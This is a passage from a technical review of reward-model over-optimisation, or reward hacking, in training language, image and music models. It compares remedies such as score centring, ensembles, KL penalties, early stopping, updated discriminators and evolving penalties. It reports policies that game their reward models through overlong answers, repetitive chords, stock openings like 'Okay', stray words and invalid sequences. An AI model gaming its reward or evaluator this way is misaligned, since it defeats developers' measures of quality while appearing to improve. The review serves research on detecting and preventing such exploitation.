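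ArtifactReward raised realism in every row, but it lowered the aesthetic score of the HPS-trained policies, from 0.612 to 0.547 for the smaller one and from 0.653 to 0.582 for the larger. This drop may not matter if the earlier scores partly reflected garish colour. More seriously, GPT-4o and the model behind ArtifactReward are both general vision-language models answering similar questions, so they might miss the same faults, and no people rated the results. Two other judge models, fine-tuned to rate images, also mostly favoured the policies trained with ArtifactReward, but by smaller margins.

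### A reward model trained without labels

The most direct evidence on label-free reward models comes from web-text experiments by Fan and colleagues. They trained two versions of their 3-billion-parameter reward model, one with score centring (the penalty on large scores) and one without. They used each version to select from up to 32 answers that an 8-billion-parameter policy gave to each GSM8K maths problem. The gold reward was the share of correct answers, so errors in a learned judge could not distort it.

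With centring, accuracy rose with N and then levelled off. Without centring, it peaked at a small N, then declined, and at larger N fell below that of a random choice. At its best N, the uncentred version gained 2.8 points over the same reward model before training. The centred version gained about twice as much, 5.2 or 5.4 points (the paper gives both figures).

Thirty-two samples amount to only 2.5 nats of KL divergence, where the gold reward in the worked example would still be rising. The uncentred reward model had already done more harm than good by that point, so if the formula applies to it at all, its ratio of b to a must have been much larger than in the example. This failure was hard to predict from its benchmark results. On the maths questions of RewardBench 2, its best gain was 16.9 points, compared with 16.4 for the centred version.

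Although this is a single comparison on one set of problems with one policy, it shows that a reward model built without preference labels can be over-optimised at values of N that developers routinely use, and that a small change to the training loss can prevent this over the same range. GAN-RM's safety run, in which pictures followed their prompts less closely as they became safer, may be another case, but it lacks the series of measurements needed to tell.

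### Heavy-tailed errors

Fan and colleagues suggest that the uncentred reward model mistakenly gave a few answers extremely high scores. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the margins between the real continuation and the misplaced ones grow. When the labels are noisy, large margins can reflect accidental features of the text. As N grows, the policy's answers are more likely to include one with such a score.

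*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward model's errors have a heavy tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Incomes have a heavy tail, while normal distributions have light tails.

The proof constructs a policy that behaves exactly as before except on rare occasions, when it produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the policy does this with probability 10/t and the error exceeds t, so the average score rises by about 10 or more. Let q be the starting policy's chance of producing such an output. The KL divergence is then roughly (10/t)·ln((10/t)/q), which gives the following values in nats:

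| Starting policy's chance of an error above t | t = 1,000 | t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy tail) | 0.09 | 0.0014 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can keep its gain of 10 while the divergence shrinks towards zero, by making its errors rarer and larger. No fixed weight on the KL penalty prevents this. The gold reward stays close to its starting level because nearly all the outputs are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. With a light tail, the same gain always requires a substantial divergence, so the penalty works.

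Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and if quality itself has no upper limit. Shortcuts violate the independence condition because they make the error depend on the same features as quality. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent.

A related theorem concerns a developer who accepts only outputs that score above a threshold. If the scoring errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted outputs returns to that of unselected outputs as the threshold rises. Selecting with a high threshold resembles best-of-N with a very large N, and the theorem would explain why the uncentred reward model's accuracy declined.

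Heavy-tailed errors alone don't explain why accuracy fell below that of a random choice. Errors that are independent of correctness, however large, can make selection no worse than chance. The highest-scoring answers can be worse than average only if the errors favour wrong answers, which would happen if the reward model gave higher scores for some feature that is more common in wrong answers. Heavy tails are therefore at most part of the explanation, unless accuracy fell below the random baseline by chance.

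Centring must have helped by changing which answers came top. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so compressing every score by the same rule would have made no difference. The penalty presumably discouraged the reward model from relying on features that produced extreme scores during training.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, both trained on preferences, have heavy tails. The scores of the 7-billion-parameter Starling reward model were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but harder to classify on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The researchers also used an automated search to find token sequences with very high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats. Both reward models therefore appear to have light tails, which suggests but doesn't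 prove that their errors do too. Similar tests on a web-trained reward model, with and without centring, would show whether Fan and colleagues are right about the cause.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output. Coste and colleagues trained five on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

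Suppose five reward models give a flawed answer scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0, and a good answer 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5 and 1.5. The flawed answer has the higher mean, 2.0 against 1.5, because one model overrates it. Comparing the lowest scores instead favours the good answer, 1.4 against 0.9. Subtracting half the variance from the mean, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues, reduces the flawed answer's score to about 0 and leaves the good answer's at about 1.5.

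In best-of-N experiments with up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious rules eliminated over-optimisation. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Simply averaging the ensemble's scores still led to over-optimisation with the noisy labels. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

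Using five reward models means training all five and, more importantly, running all five on every output. This takes little compute if the models are small scoring heads that share one frozen encoder, as in GAN-RM, but a lot if they are large judges.

An ensemble detects only errors on which its members disagree. Five classifiers trained on the same 500 ornate pictures might disagree about details that each has memorised, but all would reward ornament. Even different kinds of reward can share a fault. In the combined reward of Hong and colleagues, neither HPS nor the detector reliably identifies a malformed body. Ensembles therefore work well against random error but not against shortcuts or missing dimensions. Shared faults are especially likely with target examples and constructed pairs, because every member learns from the same collection or rule.

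### KL penalties

A KL penalty needs little extra computation, but it restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point, whatever the weight on the penalty. The penalty worked like early stopping, because it made the policy stop moving sooner. At a given KL distance, it raised the score on the reward model but not the gold reward. Lambert, however, writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. Training settings may explain the disagreement, since Gao and colleagues thought their result could be sensitive to them.

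Coste and colleagues found that, with a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating over-optimisation required a penalty weight of 0.2, which sacrificed much of the possible improvement. With a cautious ensemble of reward models, a weight of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce the improvement.

A KL penalty also limited reward gains in image generation. When Mao and colleagues added one to SD3's training, the model's PickScore rose by only 0.14, compared with 1.12 without it. They report that visual quality suffered as well. In their account, a large penalty blocks learning, while a small one fails to prevent over-optimisation. However, they were arguing for a rival method, and they give results for only one penalised run per reward.

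Kwa and colleagues recommend rewards with light tails or an upper limit. GAN-RM's confidence score already has an upper limit of 1. A limit protects reinforcement learning from the extreme case in their proof, because no single output can then raise the average reward by much. It doesn't protect best-of-N sampling or correct a reward model that has learned a shortcut.

### Early stopping

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak of the gold reward, which works whatever the cause of over-optimisation. In the rubric experiments described earlier, this would have kept more of the gain than dropping random criteria did. But stopping early can't raise the peak, so if the reward model has bad shortcuts, the policy improves only a little before training has to stop.

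The peak is hard to find because the reward model's own score keeps rising. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 human comparisons, so checking ten stages of training would take about 4,000. That is far fewer than PickScore's million, but it still means collecting preference labels for a method meant to avoid them. A learned scorer could replace the human raters, but if it shares the reward model's errors, relying on it will mean stopping too late. For best-of-N, the curve is so flat around its peak that a cautious choice of N gives close to the maximum. In the worked example, anything from 30 to 600 samples gives at least 95% of it.

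### The number of target examples

None of the studies described here varies the number of target examples while measuring gold reward under increasing optimisation. A developer with 500 target images therefore can't tell from them how soon a policy would over-optimise a classifier trained on those images, or whether using 5,000 would delay it.

Two studies varied the number of examples used to train the reward model, but neither shows how that number affects over-optimisation of a fixed one. Liu and colleagues compared 50, 250 and 500 targets for GAN-RM, but measured only FID after one round of DPO. Mao and colleagues compared 200, 500 and 1,000 reference images. The trained policies' similarity to the references, measured with the DINO image encoder, was 0.621, 0.618 and 0.619 respectively, against 0.592 for untrained SD3. These scores measure resemblance only at the end of training, and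 the discriminator kept learning as the policy changed, so the result doesn't apply to a fixed reward model.

The threshold of 2,000 comparisons from the 2022 experiment doesn't apply here either. That experiment used pairs of answers from the same policy, which are harder to tell apart than a Midjourney picture and an SD1.5 picture. The threshold also isn't universal, since Tao and colleagues got useful selections from 1,000 labelled pairs.

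The missing experiment would need fairly few resources with best-of-N. One could train classifiers on 50, 500 and 5,000 targets, use each to select images from the same pool of 1,000 per prompt, and ask people to compare the selections at several values of N. If small target sets mainly add random error, human preference for their classifiers' selections should rise more slowly with N but keep rising. If the classifiers instead learn accidental features of a few images, and those features make pictures worse, preference for the small-set selections should peak early and then fall.

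## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping all leave the reward models unchanged. Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs as the policy changes. This is expensive with a fixed set of preference labels, because the labels compare older outputs and people have to judge the new ones. A discriminator trained on target examples needs no new judgements, because it treats whatever the policy produces as a negative example. Reinforcement learning already generates those outputs.

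GAN-RM retrains its classifier once in each of its three rounds. Other methods retrain the discriminator every few steps, or at every step.

### What retraining changes

In the example of good and ornate outputs, the first classifier adds 4.39 to the score for ornament and 1.39 for goodness. Suppose training on this score raises the share of ornate outputs from 10% to 90%, matching the share among the targets, but leaves the share of good ones at 50%. A frozen classifier would keep adding 4.39 for ornament, while a retrained one would add nothing for ornament and still add 1.39 for goodness. With the retrained classifier, the policy can raise its reward only by producing more good outputs.

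If the policy overshoots and 98% of its outputs become ornate, the retrained classifier subtracts ln(49/9), or about 1.7, for ornament. A frozen classifier never makes this correction. Since real pictures vary in how ornate they are, it may keep rewarding pictures more ornate than any target.

Retraining also helps with exploits that emerge during training, because an exploit that is rare among the targets loses its reward as the policy uses it more. Suppose 1% of the targets are answers of more than 1,000 tokens, and so are 1% of the policy's first answers. The first discriminator gets little training signal from such answers and may overrate them by accident. If training leads the policy to exploit this and half of its answers become that long, the ideal retrained discriminator scores a long answer ln 99, or about 4.6, below an otherwise similar short one.

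A fully updated discriminator can't lead the policy past the targets, because once the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the targets, the ideal discriminator gives every output the same score.

### A frozen discriminator against an updated one

The most direct test of updating the reward model uses text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Ma and colleagues later built on. The policy first learns to imitate about 200,000 answers from the teacher, GPT-5 Chat, in one pass through the data. During this pass, the discriminator, a copy of the policy with an added scoring layer, learns to score the teacher's answers above the policy's.

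Two adversarial passes follow. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and GRPO trains it on the discriminator's scores. The discriminator then trains on eight new pairs, each with the teacher's answer and one of the policy's.

For comparison, Ye, Dong and colleagues froze the policy after the imitation stage and trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the policy with it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers average 329 tokens on the main test set. With the updated discriminator, they saw no such sign over what they describe as thousands of steps. Their stated settings give a run of about 2,400 steps, about 1,600 of them adversarial, so the updated discriminator lasted at least five times as long as the frozen one.

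The frozen discriminator had little other protection against over-optimisation, because the KL penalty in these experiments had a weight of only 0.001. Coste and colleagues needed 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation with a single reward model and noisy labels. The experiments therefore show that updating the discriminator works much better than freezing it with a very weak penalty, but they don't compare updating against a stronger penalty or an ensemble.

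GAD also produced better answers than imitation alone. GPT-4o scored each answer against a reference answer that it had written itself, and a score of 50 means that the two were equally good. These are the results on the main test set:

| Policy | Score before training | Score after imitation | Score after GAD | Tokens before training | Tokens after GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 438 |
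| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 395 |

The teacher scores 51.7, slightly below the largest policy. But GAD lengthens the answers of all five policies, leaving them 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's. An ideal updated discriminator would have corrected this excess length. Ye, Dong and colleagues chose each reported checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, considering only checkpoints with answers of acceptable length. This rule would have excluded any checkpoint with runaway length, so we can't tell from the table whether any occurred.

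Part of the improvement may come from length, since model judges tend to favour longer answers, but human evaluators also preferred GAD. In almost every setting, it won more than half of its comparisons with the original and imitation-trained policies and lost fewer than 30%. The human evaluators did not compare it with the policy trained with the frozen discriminator.

When Ma and colleagues trained two of the same policies with GAD, its average lead over imitation across four test sets ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the policy and which of three models judged the answers.

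### Correcting a reward model for images

Mao and colleagues developed Adv-GRPO for image generators. They used it to repair PickScore, the label-trained scorer that had lowered Stable Diffusion 3's image quality when used as a fixed reward. Their reference images come from Qwen-Image, a different generator, which made eight for each prompt.

Many of these references looked good but scored low on existing reward models. Mao and colleagues therefore retrain the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the references higher whenever the policy's images outscore them on average. This assumes that the references are better than the policy's images. If the policy surpassed Qwen-Image, the retraining would teach PickScore to penalise the improvement.

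They also used DINO, an image encoder trained only on images, to build a reward without preference labels. A small scoring layer on top of the frozen encoder learns to distinguish reference images from the policy's images. It scores the whole image and randomly selected patches, and the whole-image score gets 70% of the weight in the reward. The loss is zero once a reference image scores above 1 and a generated image scores below −1, so training doesn't keep widening the gap between them. The layer takes ten training steps for each policy step.

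Twelve experts compared images from the different policies, using 100 prompts for each reward setting. The results section reports these win rates:

| Reward used in training | Compared with | Measure | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated PickScore | Fixed PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Updated PickScore | Untrained SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| Updated DINO classifier | Untrained SD3 | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
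| Updated DINO classifier | Fixed DINO similarity | Image quality | 66.3% |
| Updated DINO classifier | Fixed DINO similarity | Aesthetics | 75.2% |
| Text accuracy and similarity to references | Text accuracy alone | Aesthetics | 85.3% |

(The paper's introduction attributes the 70% to aesthetics, but the abstract agrees with the results section.)

The first row is the best evidence for updating the reward model. The two policies reached almost the same score on the original PickScore, 22.78 with updates and 22.82 without, so the policy trained with updates didn't win just by optimising PickScore less. The preference for it is clear even with the margin of error of about 9 percentage points that comes from using 100 prompts.

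The comparison with fixed DINO similarity is less clean, because a classifier that separates two groups of images differs from a measure of similarity to a reference even when the classifier isn't updated. The last row doesn't involve updating. A program that checks the spelling in a picture can't learn from references, so Mao and colleagues added a second reward for CLIP similarity to a reference image.

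Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the policy trained on the updated PickScore still tended to lose image quality compared with untrained SD3. Training with the DINO reward improved aesthetics, image quality and agreement with the prompt. It also raised text-rendering accuracy from 59% to 69% and the score on GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, from 0.61 to 0.69. As with GAN-RM, some of these gains may come from indirectly distilling the generator that supplied the targets.

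### Chords for a live melody

A discriminator can also restrain another reward instead of replacing it. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without access to upcoming notes. Its main reward measures how well the chords fit the melody. This reward comes from models trained on automatic comparisons that rank a melody's real chords above chords from another piece.

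Policies exploit this reward by playing a few safe chords over and over. Wu and colleagues already had a rule against playing the same chord more than four times in a row, but a policy can satisfy it by alternating between two chords. One musician complained that an earlier system, trained under the same kind of rule, "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

To fix this, they train a discriminator to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real pieces. If D is the probability it assigns to a sequence being real, the policy earns an extra reward of −ln(1 − D). A dull sequence that fits the melody earns little of this extra reward because it looks unlike real music, while a varied sequence that ignores the melody loses the main reward.

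Wu and colleagues limited how quickly the discriminator could learn. It trained once every five policy updates for the first 200, and after that only when its reward had averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to D = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the discriminator then stayed frozen until the policy was fooling it fairly often. Over 1,000 policy updates, it trained 67 times, 27 of them after the first 200 updates.

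In the table, harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct patterns in a set of outputs. The unfamiliar melodies come from a collection that Wu and colleagues kept out of training.

| Chords | Harmony, test melodies | Diversity, test melodies | Harmony, unfamiliar melodies | Diversity, unfamiliar melodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
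| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, updated discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real pieces | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. This held across three training runs of each version, and the gain in diversity also appeared when Wu and colleagues replaced their reinforcement learning algorithm with a version of GRPO. They didn't test a frozen discriminator, so the results show that adding a discriminator helps, but not whether updating it does.

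In a study with 12 experienced musicians, the new system had the highest average rating on all three questions. It scored significantly higher than the earlier system on adapting quickly and on giving players a sense of control. But the two systems also differed in their training data and in a term that encourages variety, and the musicians didn't try the new system without its discriminator.

### Old faults can return

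A discriminator that is updated during training can forget faults it learned to penalise earlier. Ma and colleagues describe a policy whose faults alternate between hallucinated answers and unhelpful refusals. Suppose the teacher gives 90% correct answers, 5% hallucinations and 5% refusals. The table shows the ideal score for each type of answer, ln(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability of giving it and q is the policy's. The policy's errors shift from mostly hallucinations to mostly refusals, while its share of correct answers stays at 50%.

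| Negatives used in training | Correct | Hallucinated | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with 45% hallucinations, 5% refusals | 0.59 | −2.20 | 0 |
| Policy with 5% hallucinations, 45% refusals | 0.59 | 0 | −2.20 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.59 | −1.61 | −1.61 |

Once the policy has switched to refusals, the new discriminator scores a hallucination 2.2 higher than a refusal. The policy can then raise its reward by going back to hallucinating, after which the scores reverse again. Mixing old outputs into the negatives keeps the scores of both hallucinations and refusals well below that of a correct answer.

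Ma and colleagues' method applies this idea through persistent negatives. It keeps a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draws half of each discriminator batch from it. The policy still trains only on its newest outputs, and the discriminator trains on the same number of comparisons as in GAD. The pool may prevent rapid swings between faults, but it covers only about the last 16 steps, so if a fault returned after 100 steps, the pool would no longer contain earlier examples of it.

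Persistent negatives raised the average score over four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points compared with GAD. Ma and colleagues trained each of two policies three times with each method. Persistent negatives scored higher in all 24 comparisons, which covered both policies, three judges and the four test sets. Ma and colleagues note that these results aren't independent, because they share prompts and reference answers.

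The discriminator was also steadier with persistent negatives. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the policy. In one run of 748 updates, this accuracy fell below chance (50%) six times with GAD, reaching a low of 41%, and once with persistent negatives, at 46%. When accuracy is below 50%, the discriminator usually scores the policy's answer above the teacher's, so its reward is probably misleading.

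These dips were rare with either method. Average accuracy was 89% with GAD and 90% with persistent negatives, so the policies never came close to matching the teacher, the point at which an ideal discriminator would give every output the same score. At this level of accuracy, the more immediate danger is that the discriminator is too good.

### A discriminator that is too strong

A discriminator that separates targets from outputs almost perfectly may have learned only one obvious difference, such as layout. Its loss is then close to zero, so further training teaches it little else. If every output from the policy has the same layout, the discriminator's scores don't show which is best, and GRPO mostly magnifies noise.

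In the GAD experiments, policies scored lower when the discriminator had a greater advantage over them. When the 3-billion-parameter policy trained against a discriminator with 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, its score fell from 48.9 to 47.8, barely above the 47.5 from imitation alone. Doubling the discriminator's size lowered the 7-billion-parameter policy's score by only 0.3 points. Skipping the imitation stage, which leaves the policy's answers easy for the discriminator to recognise, lowered that policy's score from 50.8 to 49.7.

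A discriminator can also be too weak. When Ye, Dong and colleagues skipped the discriminator's initial training but kept the policy's initial training, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below the score from imitation alone.

No single update schedule seems to suit every case. Mao and colleagues updated their DINO classifier ten times for each policy update, while Wu and colleagues began with one discriminator update for every five policy updates, a fifty-fold difference. The DINO classifier could probably learn so often because only its small scoring layer changed, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a whole network and had to limit how often they updated it.

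### Exploits that updating misses

Retraining corrects only the differences that the discriminator can detect, so it doesn't help with flaws that a frozen encoder barely represents or that are just as common among the targets. As training removes the detectable exploits, those that remain will tend to be the ones the discriminator misses. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots.

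The survey offers this as part of a hypothesis. The experiments on GAD and persistent negatives might not reveal such a blind spot, because they measure quality with general models as judges, and these may miss the same subtle errors as a discriminator built from a language model.

The failure was more obvious in the music experiments, when Wu and colleagues removed their hand-written penalties but kept the updated discriminator. The policy then produced invalid chord sequences that were too faulty to score meaningfully. Real pieces contain no such sequences, so a well-trained discriminator should have rejected them at once. Restoring just the penalty for invalid sequences brought harmony back to 0.488 and diversity to 25.1, close to the full method's scores. Updating the discriminator therefore doesn't replace simple checks where a developer can write them.

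Updating the reward model also makes progress harder to monitor. The scores at step 100 and step 1,000 come from different reward models, so a rising average may mean that the policy improved or that the updated reward model gives the same outputs higher scores. Developers need a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, to tell the difference.

### Penalties written during training

Developers who have a reward model trained on human labels can update the reward without retraining that model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) do this with Dynalize, a method described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent outputs with their scores, looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to encourage, and can add one penalty to a list. A smaller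 model checks every output against the list, and each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty is removed once none of the sampled outputs triggers it.

A 35-billion-parameter policy was trained for 200 steps on each of two tasks: replying to people in clinical counselling and writing short stories. The counselling reward model learned from psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model learned from readers' preferences. Separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for stories, served as the gold reward.

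| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy trained on the reward model alone, its reward score kept rising while its benchmark results peaked and then fell. The penalties reduced the fall and also raised the peak, which early stopping can't do. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the main counselling results, but the final gap was slightly larger when a model from another company judged them.

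Many of the exploits were habits that would be harmless in a single output. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. An updated discriminator could also have caught these habits. If 1% of real counsellors' replies began with "Okay", beginning a reply that way would lower its ideal score by about 5.0. Dynalize needs no real replies, but it relies on a language model to judge which habits are bad. Its penalties are written in plain words, so a developer can read them and delete any that are mistaken.

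Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the counselling reward model by retraining it once. To the original 30,000 or so pairs they added about 15,000 built from the policy's outputs, each pairing a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalty with a reply that triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model again improved and then declined, mostly through different exploits. The old reward model agreed with held-out preferences 78.5% of the time and the new one 78.6%, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the new weaknesses. Retraining once was evidently not enough, which supports correcting the reward throughout training.

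Dynalize can act only after an exploit has appeared in several outputs, and the checking model has to read every output. In the counselling run, the most common habits became rarer but never disappeared, so their penalties stayed on the list until the end.

### Few examples or many

Most of this evidence comes from large datasets. The only direct comparison of frozen and updated discriminators used about 200,000 teacher answers, and the work on persistent negatives used 192,014. The music discriminator learned from about 23,000 pieces, and the counselling reward model in Dynalize from about 30,000 preference pairs.

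Mao and colleagues provide the main evidence for using small reference sets, having found that 200 references worked about as well as 1,000. But they measured resemblance with DINO, the same encoder used in the reward, and they report human ratings only for the main experiments, which had eight references for every prompt.

Updating the discriminator may be riskier with few targets because it trains on each one more often. GAD runs about 1,600 adversarial steps with 256 prompts each, and its discriminator sees every teacher answer twice. With only 500 targets, the same schedule would use each one about 800 times. That repetition makes the discriminator more likely to memorise the targets, as Xu and Denil saw with 50 recordings, even if it is only a small layer on a frozen encoder.

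A developer with 500 targets could keep 100 of them out of training and regularly score them with the discriminator. If their scores fall towards those of the policy's outputs while the other 400 targets still score highly, the discriminator is memorising the training targets. This check needs no new labels, but it doesn't show whether the discriminator has learned to reward quality or just decorative style.
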